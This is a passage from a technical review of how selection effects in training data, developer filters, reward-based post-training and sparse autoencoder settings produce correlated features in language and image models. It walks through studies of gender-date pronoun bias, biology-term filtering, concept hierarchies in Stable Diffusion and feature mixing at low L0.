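Comparing collections of text would be a stronger check, because different selection rules are unlikely to create the same pattern by accident. All three analyses of the months used Wikipedia, so they are weaker evidence than three analyses of different collections would be. However, Prieto and colleagues found a circle for the days of the week in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The night sky offers a wider comparison. Storan and colleagues found that five of the seven language models they examined arrange stars and other celestial objects in patterns that match positions on a sphere. They found a weaker version in word embeddings trained on just four astronomy books, chosen because they were guides to the stars.

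Star guides mention neighbouring stars together because of the stars' positions in the sky, not because of how the books were chosen. Choosing star guides was still a form of selection, and it probably made the pattern much easier to see. Selection and a shared cause worked together here, since the choice of books determined how strongly the hidden variable, the stars' positions, showed up in the text.

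Many other correlated features lack this kind of support. Formal vocabulary, long sentences and correct spelling could all result from a hidden variable such as the writer's education. They also fall roughly on a single scale from casual to polished, a pattern that one quality score could create or strengthen.

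## Selection in the making of the training data

A training corpus is the result of several rounds of selection. Someone has to think a person or event worth writing about, the text has to reach the internet, a crawler has to collect it, and the developer's filters have to keep it. By the selection formula given earlier, any of these steps can make two features correlated unless the features' effects on a text's chance of passing multiply.

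The cleanest evidence that models learn such links comes from experiments in which researchers filtered the data themselves. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filters a set of restaurant reviews, keeping only positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that don't. The odds ratio among the kept reviews is therefore infinite, whatever it was before filtering. A model trained on the 4,038 remaining reviews learns to predict positive sentiment when "ambiance" appears. Diners' opinions can't explain a link this strict, because 4,279 reviews in the test set break it.

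No developer would filter a real corpus this way on purpose, so selection matters in ordinary training data only if some natural process filters it similarly. The most developed proposal for such a process concerns who gets written about.

### Who gets written about

McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, asks the reader to guess the gender of someone born in 1801. A coin toss is as good a method as any for a random person, but "man" is the better guess if the person has a Wikipedia page, because few women of that period had access to the resources that lead to public recognition. The gender gap among people with Wikipedia pages should be smaller for those born in 2001.

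In McMilin's causal graph, date and gender both influence a person's access to resources, which influences whether a biography of them exists. Access is a collider, so date and gender become dependent in a corpus of biographies even though they are independent among people in general. Place can replace date in the graph, since women's access also differs between countries.

Inequality between men and women creates this correlation only if it changes over time, as McMilin assumes. Suppose that for every 10,000 men and 10,000 women, biographers wrote about 4 men and 1 woman from an early period, and 8 men and 4 women from a later one. The odds ratio between "woman" and "later period" is 1 in the population and (4 × 4) / (1 × 8) = 2 in the biographies. If the later figures were 8 men and 2 women, the odds ratio in the biographies would also be 1, although women would still have only a fifth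 of the biographies.

### A simulation with five equations

A model might learn this correlation without needing it to make predictions. McMilin (2024) argues in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* that the correlation affects predictions mainly when the input doesn't determine the answer, and illustrates this with a simulation. Each N below is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

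- G = 10 N₁
- W = 5 N₂
- S = 1 if W + G + N₃ > 20, and 0 otherwise
- X = W + γG + N₄
- Y = γX + G + N₅

G stands for gender and W for something unrelated, such as the date. S determines whether a case enters the dataset, X is the input, and Y is the answer to predict. Setting γ to 1 gives a well-specified task, in which the input carries information about G and influences the answer. Setting γ to 0 removes both links, so the input contains only W and noise.

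McMilin says that about 5% of cases pass the threshold, but the equations give 3.7%. Among these cases, W and G correlate at about −0.69, because a case with a low W needs a high G to pass. The effect on the prediction depends on γ, as shown by the values below, which are calculated from the equations. The slope is the change in the best straight-line prediction of Y when X rises by 1.

| Task | Slope, all cases | Slope, selected cases | Correlation, all cases | Correlation, selected cases |
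|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well specified (γ = 1) | 1.79 | 1.76 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Unspecified (γ = 0) | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.66 |

In the unspecified task, X does not help predict Y in the full population, but it is quite useful in the selected data, so a model trained on those data will use it.

The well-specified case is stable partly because the selection score is W + G plus noise, as is the input when γ is 1. Selecting cases by their input doesn't change how the answer depends on the input, and the selection here is close to that. If the score were G − W, the slope would fall from 1.79 to 1.55. An informative input therefore reduces the effect of selection but removes it only when the input fully determines the answer. For example, a sentence that calls its subject "the man" almost determines that the pronoun will be "he".

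McMilin also cites a 2014 theorem by Elias Bareinboim, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl. Under this theorem, an analyst can recover the true relation between input and answer from selected data alone only if selection is independent of the answer once the input is known. The unspecified task violates this condition, so more data selected in the same way would not help. The analyst would need outside information, such as a census.

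### The pronoun test

*Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) looks for the effect in real models by having them fill in the blank in sentences that state only that a person exists at some time or place, such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" or "In Mali, ___ will be an adult". The dates start in 1801, and the countries are the ten lowest and ten highest in the World Economic Forum's 2021 ranking of gender equality. The sentences leave out old age because women outnumber men in that age group in many countries.

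The test used large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models trained to fill in missing words. To estimate a rough upper limit on the effect, McMilin further trained a smaller BERT on about 105,000 Wikipedia biographies to predict hidden gendered words. The table gives the slope of the predicted probability per step along the list of dates or countries, with the correlation in brackets.

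| Model | Dates, female words | Dates, male words | Countries, female words | Countries, male words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained further on biographies | 0.558 (0.93) | −0.558 (−0.93) | 0.817 (0.76) | −0.817 (−0.76) |
| BERT large | 0.235 (0.83) | −0.016 (−0.12) | 0.381 (0.48) | −0.589 (−0.70) |
| RoBERTa large | 0.149 (0.76) | −0.055 (−0.29) | 0.277 (0.72) | −0.247 (−0.53) |

BERT large becomes about 7 percentage points more likely to choose a female word between the first country and the last. Female words also become more likely with later dates, as the theory predicts, but male words barely become less likely, which fits the theory less well. McMilin notes that both models predict more gendered words, both male and female, for dates after 2000, and attributes this to other selection pressures in their training data.

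The 2024 paper extended the test to 3,000 sentences and fourteen models, from BERT to GPT-4 Turbo Preview, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Models that continue a text, such as the GPT family, received each sentence in a short prompt asking for the missing gendered pronoun. McMilin reports the slopes only in charts. BERT, RoBERTa and the GPT models generally showed similar patterns, while BART and UL2, which were trained on a mixture of tasks, showed the weakest patterns. A thousandfold difference in model size had little effect on the slopes, but training on instructions and human feedback after pretraining had a larger effect.

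McMilin then tested whether the date matters less when the sentence specifies the gender. One sentence says that the doctor told the man that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination. Changing the date at the start of the sentence from 1901 to 2016 moved RoBERTa large's prediction by 0.1 percentage points. With "someone" in place of "the man", the same change moved it by 16.4 points. McMilin then used the size of the shift to classify 480 sentences about 60 occupations, counting the gender as unspecified if the prediction moved by more than 0.5 points. For the best models, this method had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on sentences with and without a specified gender) of about 85%. It worked poorly for GPT-4, identifying only 24% of the sentences with unspecified gender.

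### What the test cannot exclude

These results are good evidence that the models learned a link between date and gender and rely on it when the input contains no better cue, but much weaker evidence that selection produced the link. A model would rely on a link from any source in the same way, so the contrast between "the man" and "someone" doesn't favour selection over the alternatives.

An alternative explanation is that the language changed. Writers once used "he" for a person of unknown gender much more often than they do now, so a text's date would influence its pronouns directly, even in a corpus that covered everyone equally.

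Real historical differences are harder to separate from selection. Most members of parliament in 1850 were men, and a complete and fair record of parliaments would show this. The resulting correlation is real among members of parliament, but if the population is everyone alive in 1850, it counts as selection, because it comes from looking only at people in public life. The correlation is misleading in McMilin's sentences, which are about people in general, but a model that uses it to guess the gender of an unnamed minister in 1850 will usually be right.

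The experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of the training data used the names of Reddit forums. RoBERTa's training data included web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and BERT's did not. When McMilin ordered the forum names by the share of women among their commenters, the slope for female words was 0.071 for RoBERTa and 0.006 for BERT. The difference is in the expected direction, but the two models differ in other ways, and forum names are often not neutral. McMilin dropped them from the later papers because she could not confidently identify neutral ones.

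A direct test would compare corpora selected in known ways, as in the restaurant experiment. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) also attributes links between events and answers to selection during data collection, but only as a modelling assumption, so it adds no evidence.

All of McMilin's models date from early 2024 or before, and nobody seems to have repeated the date and place test on newer ones. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports the most similar recent experiment, on open models including OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B. The test sentences have two people and a blank, as in "The mechanic called to inform the customer that ___ had completed the repair". When another sentence was added with a pronoun for the customer, that pronoun became the best predictor of the model's answer,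 although it should not affect the choice of pronoun for the mechanic. The correlation with gender stereotypes found without the added sentence weakened or disappeared. Newer models thus still use irrelevant information when the gender is unspecified. The result also suggests that the date effect might disappear in longer texts, which contain more irrelevant information.

Two other studies affect the interpretation of McMilin's slopes. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that prompts with instructions and a reference to gender make models prefer "they" and avoid "he". McMilin gave the GPT models prompts containing both but gave BERT only the sentence, so their effect sizes are hard to compare. *SPAGBias* (2026) found associations between gender and kinds of place in GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2. The bias was stronger in the larger models of a family, whereas McMilin found that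 model size has little effect. However, men and women may use some kinds of place unequally, so these associations are even harder to attribute to selection.

### Filters that developers write

Deliberate filters are easier to study because developers can state the rule. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data to keep a model from learning facts relevant to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained two or more of these terms, or 8.42% of the main pretraining documents. A weaker version sent those documents to a classifier, a small model trained to recognise the topic, and dropped only the ones the classifier flagged.

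The strong filter may keep a document with one blocklist term, but it removes every document with two or more. No two of these terms therefore appear together in the training data, even if they nearly always do in the scientific literature, and the selection formula gives an odds ratio of 0 between them among the kept documents.

The effect on broader features is milder. Suppose that blocklist terms occur independently, and that a document has one on average if it discusses viruses, one if it discusses laboratory methods, two if it discusses both and none otherwise. A document with m terms on average has at most one, and so passes the filter, with probability (1 + m)e⁻ᵐ. The filter then keeps 41% of documents with both features, 74% of those with one and all of those with neither. In the selection formula the exponentials cancel, so the odds ratio between the features is multiplied by (3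 × 1) / (2 × 2) = 0.75. A stricter rule that dropped a document for a single term would remove more text, but it would keep a share e⁻ᵐ, so the factor would be exactly 1, leaving the odds ratio unchanged.

The classifier stage may link a document's topic to its length. Long documents don't fit into the classifier, so O'Brien and colleagues split them into chunks and flag the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. Suppose each chunk of a biology document has an independent 5% chance of scoring above the threshold. Then a document with one chunk is kept 95% of the time, and a document with ten chunks is kept 60% of the time. If all non-biology documents are kept, filtering multiplies the odds ratio between "biology" and "long" by 0.63, even though length is not one of the filter's criteria.

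A filter that removes little text can still make independent features correlated. If two independent features each occur in half of all documents, and the filter removes 8.42% of the documents, all of which have both features, the odds ratio among the remaining documents falls from 1 to 0.66. Quality filters often remove far more. O'Brien and colleagues started from DCLM, a collection of web pages that had already been through a model-based quality filter.

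Suppose a quality filter scores documents by adding one point for correct spelling, one for formal vocabulary and some normally distributed noise with variance 1, and keeps those that score above 2.5. If the two features are independent and each occurs in half of all documents, the filter keeps about 11% of the documents, and the odds ratio between the features falls from 1 to 0.43. This negative correlation arises because a document with poor spelling usually needs formal vocabulary to pass. But if the developer also keeps one in twenty of the rejected documents at random, for variety, the odds ratio becomes 1.5. Most of the kept documents with neither feature are now ones chosen at random, and there are enough of them to make the correlation positive. The direction of the correlation therefore depends on details of the filter that developers may not report.

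These figures are predicted from the rules, not measured. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models' biological and general knowledge but did not evaluate correlations between features. They released models trained with and without the filters, so a researcher could run both on the same unfiltered text and compare which features fire together.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured a related effect of leaving text out. The researchers trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open language model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for toxic posts. When 4chan made up a quarter of the training data, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations was about one percentage point more accurate on average at identifying toxic text than when 4chan was left out.

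Their explanation comes from a tiny network with twelve features in four dimensions, where they measured each feature's largest overlap with any other feature's direction. Rare features overlapped most, and the overlap fell as the researchers added data containing them. This effect comes from how often a feature occurs, not from a rule that depends on two features jointly. A filter could therefore change features' directions without changing the odds ratio between any two of them.

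### Post-training as selection

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further on its own outputs, raising the probability of the ones that earn a high reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat this as selection in the biological sense. Let s be the amount of some trait in an output, and let ω be the output's new probability divided by its old one. The change in the average trait over one training step is then

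Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs)

where the covariance and the average are over the old outputs, and Δs is any change in the score that the same output receives. This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A trait that merely accompanies high reward will spread even if the reward ignores it.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on SAE latents while training a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic word problems. They froze the network up to the layer where the SAE was applied, so any given text produced the same activations throughout training, and the average activations could change only because the model was writing different texts. Latents that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. The equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes.

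They tracked the level of each SAE latent, not the correlations between them. Whether selection by reward also links features depends on the form of the reward. A common method maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The best possible solution multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(reward/β) and rescales the total to 1. Suppose the reward is a points if the output has feature A plus b points if it has feature B. The weights for outputs with both features, only A, only B and neither are then

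exp((a + b)/β), exp(a/β), exp(b/β) and 1

In the selection formula, these weights give exp((a + b)/β) × 1 / (exp(a/β) × exp(b/β)) = 1. The weighting can make both features far more common without changing their odds ratio.

A hard cut-off, by contrast, can make independent features negatively correlated. If features A and B are independent and each occurs in half of all outputs, and a filter keeps only outputs with at least one of them, the remaining outputs are equally likely to have only A, only B, or both. The probability of A rises from 1/2 to 2/3 among the kept outputs, but stays at 1/2 among those with B. The table compares this cut-off with exponential weighting and with a procedure that generates two outputs and keeps the one with more of the features, choosing at random in a tie.

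| Selection rule | Probability of A | Probability of A given B | Probability of A without B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Exponential weighting, one point per feature, β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Better of two outputs | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Keep outputs with at least one feature | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

Exponential weighting preserves the odds ratio only because the reward is a sum of separate terms. If having both features adds an extra δ to the reward, the odds ratio is multiplied by exp(δ/β). Many rewards include such an extra term. For example, an arithmetic answer may earn one point only if the model both sets up the problem and calculates correctly, so δ is 1. With β = 0.5, the odds ratio between those two features rises by a factor of about 7.4. If the reward is instead one point for having at least one of two features,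 δ is −1. As β approaches zero, this weighting approaches the hard cut-off in the last row of the table.

The result for sums may no longer hold if the reward also includes a term for something related to both A and B, such as politeness, because the average weights may not cancel. The result also applies only within each prompt. The same weighting that raises a feature from 50% to 73% of the outputs on one prompt raises it only from 99% to 99.6% on another, so the odds ratio over all prompts together can change even when it stays fixed within each one.

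The Price equation could track these links as well as levels if s were 1 for outputs with both features and 0 for the rest. In the hard cut-off example, the share of outputs with both features rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and the share with each feature rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Everything the developer is tracking has gone up, but the two features are now negatively correlated, because independent features at those levels would occur together in 4/9 of outputs, which is more than 1/3.

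## Concepts as selection variables

Besides filtering documents, selection may also explain why some combinations of features form a concept. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie et al., 2025) treats a concept such as "bicycle" as an effect of its parts. Wheels, a frame and handlebars count as a bicycle only in a suitable arrangement, so "bicycle" is a collider, and looking only at bicycles makes the parts dependent. In a picture of a bicycle, we can roughly locate the wheels from the position of the frame, but in a random heap of parts the frame's position would help very little. Correcting for this dependence as a bias would remove part of what the concept means.

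Earlier models of concept hierarchies usually point the arrows the other way, making "bicycle" a shared cause of wheels, frame and handlebars. In the simplest version, nothing else links the parts, so they are independent once we know the object is a bicycle. An image generated from such a model could easily show a wheel some distance from the frame.

Kong and colleagues number the levels of their hierarchy from abstract to concrete, so that V_l stands for the concepts at level l and V_(l+1) for their more detailed parts. A selection function g determines each concept from its parts:

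V_l := g(V_(l+1))

Natural data contain only some of the values that g could produce from arbitrary parts, because incoherent combinations rarely occur. What we observe at the lower level is therefore always the distribution of the parts given the whole. To generate a picture, the model uses these distributions from the top down:

Z_0 ~ P(Z_0), then Z_l ~ P(Z_l | Z_(l−1)) for each level in turn

Here Z_0 is the text describing the image, the levels below it hold visual concepts, and the last level is the image itself. A shared-cause hierarchy also generates images from the top down, so the two kinds of model differ in what their arrows mean and how many arrows they need.

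### Counting the arrows

Suppose a workshop has wheels and frames in three equally common sizes. It pairs them at random and keeps a pair only if the sizes match. A third of the pairs survive, and among those, wheel size perfectly predicts frame size. The selection model needs two arrows, one from each part to "bicycle". In a shared-cause model with two arrows from "bicycle" to the parts, the sizes would vary independently, and two-thirds of the bicycles would have mismatched parts. That model needs a third arrow, from frame to wheel, to make the sizes match.

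The gap widens with more parts. A concept with n parts needs n arrows in the selection model, while the shared-cause model may need those n plus one for every pair of parts, or n(n−1)/2 more. For three parts that is 3 arrows against 6, and for ten parts 10 against 55. Kong and colleagues combine this difference with a principle they call causal minimality, under which the true model is the simplest causal model that can explain the data. They conclude that the selection model is probably closer to the truth.

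Selection has less of an advantage if the shared cause can have more values. In the workshop example, we could replace "bicycle" with "small bicycle", "medium bicycle" and "large bicycle". The size then determines both parts, so two arrows are enough. Park's hidden classes work in the same way. A real bicycle would need many values to cover every design and viewpoint, so the selection model may still be simpler. But g adds complexity to that model, because it must specify which arrangements to accept. With ten parts of three sizes each, there are 59,049 combinations to accept or reject. Which model is simpler depends on whether we compare the number of arrows, the number of values or the complexity of the functions, and the argument for selection is based mainly on the number of arrows.

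A shared-cause hierarchy without additions predicts that parts are independent given the whole, so the data can rule it out. With enough extra arrows or values, the hierarchy fits the same distribution as selection, and the only reason left to favour selection is that it is simpler.

### What the theorem promises

Generative models owe part of their success to representations that they learn implicitly, as Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, observe, and these are hard to inspect. A model could draw excellent bicycles with internal features that each mix several concepts. Kong and colleagues therefore ask when the data are enough to determine the concepts. Their standard is component-wise identifiability. Let Z be the true concepts and Ẑ the learned ones. They are identified component-wise if there is a reordering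 π, and an invertible function h_i for each component, such that

Ẑ_i = h_i(Z_π(i))

Each learned component then carries the information in exactly one true concept, so a component that mixes wheel size with frame colour does not qualify. Two models count as the same if they differ only in the order of their concepts or in their units, such as inches or centimetres for wheel size.

The theorem for images has four main conditions. The image must contain complete information about the concepts, and the probability distributions must be smooth. For a whole with n parts, each arrangement of the parts must be possible under at least n + 1 values of the whole, and these values must shift the probabilities of the parts in sufficiently different directions.

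The fourth condition, sparse connectivity, introduces minimality. For every part, there must be a set of wholes that share only that part. If bicycles have wheels and handlebars, and cars have wheels and windscreens, then the two share only wheels. Kong and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a knight and a horse always appear together and a model would learn them as a single concept.

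The proof starts from the text because different descriptions shift the most abstract visual concepts in different ways. Each element of the text identifies the group of concepts it influences, and the overlaps between groups isolate single concepts. Once the top level is known, the proof uses it in place of the text to identify the level below, and so on down to the finest details.

If the true process meets these conditions, any alternative model will learn the same concepts, provided that it is also smooth and informative, generates exactly the same images, and gives no concept more parts than it has in the true process. The last requirement is a form of sparsity, which is the theoretical reason for using SAEs.

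One of the theorem's conditions seems to conflict with the model. If the whole is an exact function of its parts, as in the first equation, each arrangement of the parts is possible under only one value of the whole, but the condition requires n + 1. The theorem seems to need a noisier kind of selection, in which the same arrangement can occur with different values of the whole.

### Concept graphs in image generators

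Kong and colleagues applied the theory to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model that generates images from text by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Noise hides fine detail in the early steps, so they expected the activations to hold abstract concepts early and concrete ones later. They trained a separate SAE at each of three steps, numbered 899 (very noisy), 500 and 100 (nearly clean). Each SAE had 5,120 latents and kept only ten active.

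To connect the levels, they recorded in a yes-or-no table which SAE latents were among the most active for each of 10,000 image descriptions. They then ran the PC algorithm, a standard method that removes the link between two variables if it finds them independent given others, and orients some of the remaining links. In one resulting graph, an SAE latent from step 899 covers a cat's whole face, one from step 500 covers the middle of the face, and two from step 100 cover the eyes and mouth. Steering the whole-face latent changed the entire face and fur pattern, while steering an eye latent changed only the shape and colour of the eyes.

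Two broader measurements are also good evidence that the features run from coarse to fine. The strongest SAE latent covered 53% of the image on average at step 899, and 30% and 27% at the later steps 500 and 100. When the researchers switched it off while generating 10,000 images, a measure of perceptual change was 0.220 at step 899, 0.020 at step 500 and 0.002 at step 100. These results don't require selection as an explanation, though, because an early change also has more steps in which to spread through the image.

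Sparsity also mattered. On 100 generated images of pandas, the areas covered by different SAE latents overlapped by 11% with four latents active, 9% with ten and 24% with a hundred. Together, the latents covered 48% of the image with ten active, more than with four or a hundred. The results varied a lot between images, so the small difference in overlap between four and ten means little.

The largest practical test was removing nudity from generated images. The researchers steered against a nudity feature and compared the result with 14 existing methods on prompts designed to produce nudity. The table shows the original model and the most informative comparisons. The first four columns give the percentage of images in which a detector found nudity. The last gives FID, a measure of how far images from ordinary prompts differ from real ones. Lower is better in every column.

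| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell (average) | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 17.8 | 88.10 | 98.70 | 69.70 | 16.71 |
| Hierarchical SAE steering | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 2.11 | 17.02 |
| ConceptSteer | 0.36 | 7.02 | 1.99 | 2.11 | 18.67 |
| TRASCE | 0.45 | 1.75 | 3.97 | 0.70 | 17.41 |
| MACE | 1.51 | 0.70 | 2.82 | 1.51 | 16.80 |

Kong and colleagues' method is among the strongest overall and barely harms ordinary images. They describe it as the best on every benchmark, but MACE did better on Ring-A-Bell and several methods did better on UnlearnDiffAtk. ConceptSteer, which also uses SAEs, does nearly as well on three of the four tests, so much of the benefit seems to come simply from having sparse features.

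The method also worked on Flux.1-Schnell, a newer model with 12 billion parameters, where the Ring-A-Bell rate fell from 51.6% to 7.0%. When the method was used to remove Van Gogh's style, a classifier's recognition rate for that style fell from 95% to 30%, while the rate for other styles fell from 95% to 88%.

Image editing gives the most direct test of the hierarchy, because the researchers also ran SAE steering without it. They added a tabby pattern to cats, added mountains to landscapes and replaced rocks with tree stumps. Similarity to the original image was 0.93, 0.91 and 0.96 with the hierarchy and 0.83, 0.83 and 0.95 without it, and the edits matched the instructions about equally well. The results table marks lower similarity as better, but the accompanying text treats higher as better, which makes more sense because an edit should leave the rest of the picture alone. The hierarchy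 shows at which step to make each change and allows edits at several levels at once, such as redrawing a drink while removing its ice cubes. An editor could use it this way whether wholes cause parts or parts cause wholes.

### Reasoning as a chain of selections

The steps that a language model writes down while solving a problem also have to fit together. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu et al., 2026) models such a reasoning trace with discrete hidden variables that select two kinds of module. Skills are local operations, such as adding two numbers, and routing mechanisms determine which earlier result each operation uses. The problem statement is at the top of the hierarchy and the written words are at the bottom. As with the bicycle, the arrows point from the details to the more abstract choices. The argument is again that a top-down model would need many extra links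 to keep the steps consistent.

Under their identification theorem, the text of the traces determines the hidden choices, up to renaming, if a longer list of conditions holds. Each choice must have at least one cue in the text that depends on no other choice, different choices must leave recognisably different traces, and no two hidden variables may have exactly the same neighbours. In an algebra example, if "translate into equations" were always followed by "isolate and substitute", a learner could mistake the pair for one routine. Traces in which the first step led to elimination instead would let the learner tell them apart.

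This matters for training because example solutions tend to show the modules in the same few combinations. Reinforcement learning lets the model try other combinations and rewards the ones that reach the right answer. Let p be the probability that the model's current attempts contain some local combination of steps, Δ the amount by which that combination raises the chance of success, and r the overall success rate. Among successful attempts, the probability of the combination is higher by

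p(1 − p)Δ / r

For example, if a combination appears in 10% of attempts and raises the success rate from 20% to 50%, then the overall success rate r is 23% and the combination appears in about 22% of the successes. If the model never tries the combination, p is zero and selection cannot make it more common.

Kong, Liu and colleagues tested these ideas by training Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, on chains built from 24 string functions and ten routing mechanisms. They first trained it on correct solutions to three-step problems, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct final string. The model solved 4.8% of new four-step combinations before reinforcement learning, 14.8% after reinforcement learning on single functions, and 42.6% after reinforcement learning on three-step chains. After reinforcement learning, its accuracy on new three-step combinations was 55%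 when the example solutions had covered every function and 36% when they had left out four.

The model learned pieces that it could recombine, although three-step practice also resembles a four-step test more closely than single-step practice does. The experiment provides no evidence that details cause the abstract choices. The program that made the problems picked the functions and routing first and then computed the strings, so here the choices caused the details.

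But training does involve real selection. For each problem, the researchers generated ten solutions and kept only those with the right answer, and they later rewarded attempts whose steps worked together. The rejected attempts existed, and one could compare them with those that were kept. Nobody has a similar collection of photographs of randomly arranged bicycle parts from which the real bicycles were chosen. The selection view therefore has firmer support for reasoning traces than for pictures.

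### Which way the arrows run

Besides simplicity, Kong, Xie and colleagues appeal to identifiability to answer the worry that SAE features are arbitrary. If their conditions hold, no other sufficiently sparse model of the same images could have different concepts, which is a strong result. But the proof for images uses the arrows only to list which parts belong to which whole. Its calculations use the probability of the parts given the whole, which would be the same if the whole caused the parts and extra links kept them coherent. The theorem can therefore identify the concepts without determining the direction of causation.

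The conditions are also hard to check. Testing whether each part has its own set of wholes, or whether the learned model gives any concept too many parts, requires knowing the true graph. An image lacks complete information about a bicycle if a wall hides one of its wheels. The theorem also assumes that the model's images match the real ones perfectly, and Stable Diffusion only comes close. Kong, Xie and colleagues acknowledge relying on such assumptions, and cite work on approximate identifiability as a reason to expect useful results when the conditions nearly hold. The sparsity test on pandas provides indirect support, but it can't confirm that the SAE latents match the true concepts, because there is no list of those concepts to compare against.

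The graphs are weak evidence about direction. The standard PC algorithm assumes no hidden shared causes and no selection. It recognises a collider by finding two causes that are independent until one conditions on their effect, but in a dataset of coherent objects the parts are already dependent. Better methods are at an early stage. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias*, by Dai, Qiu and colleagues, reports that researchers had several statistical tools for finding hidden variables but had not adapted them to selection. The paper's attempt to do so covers linear models with normally distributed variables, which are very different from yes-or-no records of SAE latents.

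Successful steering shows that the features can be used to control the output, but the direction of its effects follows from the order in which the network computes. A diffusion model determines the coarse layout first, so changing a whole can alter its parts later, while a change to the parts comes too late to affect the earlier steps. Language models process the parts before the whole. When Kong, Xie and colleagues built a concept graph for Gemma 2 2B, they took the abstract concepts from the last words of a passage, and the graph had an arrow from a feature for pronouns and people in the middle of the text to a feature for humour at the end. In the theory, arrows run from parts to wholes for both kinds of network, regardless of which is computed first.

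Selection also limits what the graph can predict about changes to the parts. Chen and colleagues' warning about the order of intervention and selection applies to every part of every concept. If we fit large wheels to everything in the workshop after matching the sizes, two in three frames no longer fit. If we do it before, only large frames pass the check. An image generator steered towards large wheels might well redraw the frame to fit, but this would show only that it had learned which pictures are coherent.

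Evidence about how the objects were made would be more informative. Suppose small wheels become twice as common in the workshop as each of the other sizes. If the workshop still pairs parts at random and keeps only the matches, half of its bicycles will now be small. If it decides on a size first and then fetches the parts, a third will still be small. Real manufacturing is more like the second process, so a shared cause is the more natural explanation for actual bicycles.

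The direction may even differ from one image to the next. *Beyond DAGs* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that large collections of images and text mix two processes. Some images were made from a written description, so the text is a cause of what the image contains. Others were captioned later, so the text is an effect, as the selection model assumes. A single graph for the whole collection can show only one direction, so it will be wrong about some of the pairs.

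## Correlations produced by the measuring method

The running example assumed that both features are detected without error. In practice, researchers fill in such a table by running an SAE on inputs they choose, and both the SAE and the choice of inputs can change the counts. For example, every owl is a bird, but SAE latents for owls and for birds may never fire together.

### Too few active SAE latents

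Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose its L0, the average number of latents active on an input. Researchers usually treat this as a trade-off between a simpler description, which a smaller L0 gives, and a more accurate reconstruction of the activations, which a larger L0 gives. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features that are actually active, and that an SAE with a lower L0 can reduce its error by mixing correlated features.

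The paper gives an example with two features of equal strength at right angles. Feature 1 occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both features occur in another 40%, and neither occurs in the rest. The SAE can use only one latent at a time. If its directions match the two features exactly, it reconstructs feature 1 perfectly but loses feature 2 whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.4. If the first direction is instead a mixture of 0.6 parts feature 1 and 0.4 parts feature 2, the error rises from 0 to 0.31 when feature 1 is alone but falls from 1 to 0.08 when both are present, and the average drops to 0.154. Training minimises this error, so it moves the SAE away from the correct directions. A more general proof shows that the same pressure exists for any number of features if some inputs contain more active features than the SAE can use.

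In an experiment with five features, the mixing followed the correlations. The fifth feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. The researchers started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, slightly below the average of two active features. The directions for the four features each gained a positive amount of the fifth. With a correlation of −0.4, they gained a negative amount, so the SAE subtracted the fifth feature whenever one of the others fired. With no correlation, there was no mixing. The proof produces only positive mixing, so the evidence for subtraction comes only from experiments. The difference probably arises because practical SAEs add a constant vector to every reconstruction, which the proof leaves out. This constant can supply an average amount of the fifth feature, and the SAE then has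 to remove some of it when another feature makes the fifth less likely.

Mixing can make unrelated features look similar. If the directions of two SAE latents each have a component of 0.5 along the same third feature, the cosine between them is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even if their own features are independent and at right angles. Two components of −0.5 give the same cosine. If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, positive components can also make both latents fire when only the third feature is present.

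A larger test used 50 features with random correlations, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature exactly. With an L0 of 18, it still learned many of them, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. At an L0 of 5, this mixed SAE had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than an SAE built from the true features (4.88). Researchers often compare SAEs by their error at a given L0, which here would lead them to reject the correct one.

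The evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true features. In the 50-feature test, the average absolute cosine between SAE latents was lowest at the correct L0. The researchers measured the same quantity in SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. It rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 text classification tasks, classifiers that used only a handful of latents also performed best when L0 was near 200. Most of the open SAEs the paper surveyed have an L0 below 100. For some layers, the average cosine barely changes over a wide range of L0, so it is better for ruling out values that are too low than for finding the best one.

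### Absorption

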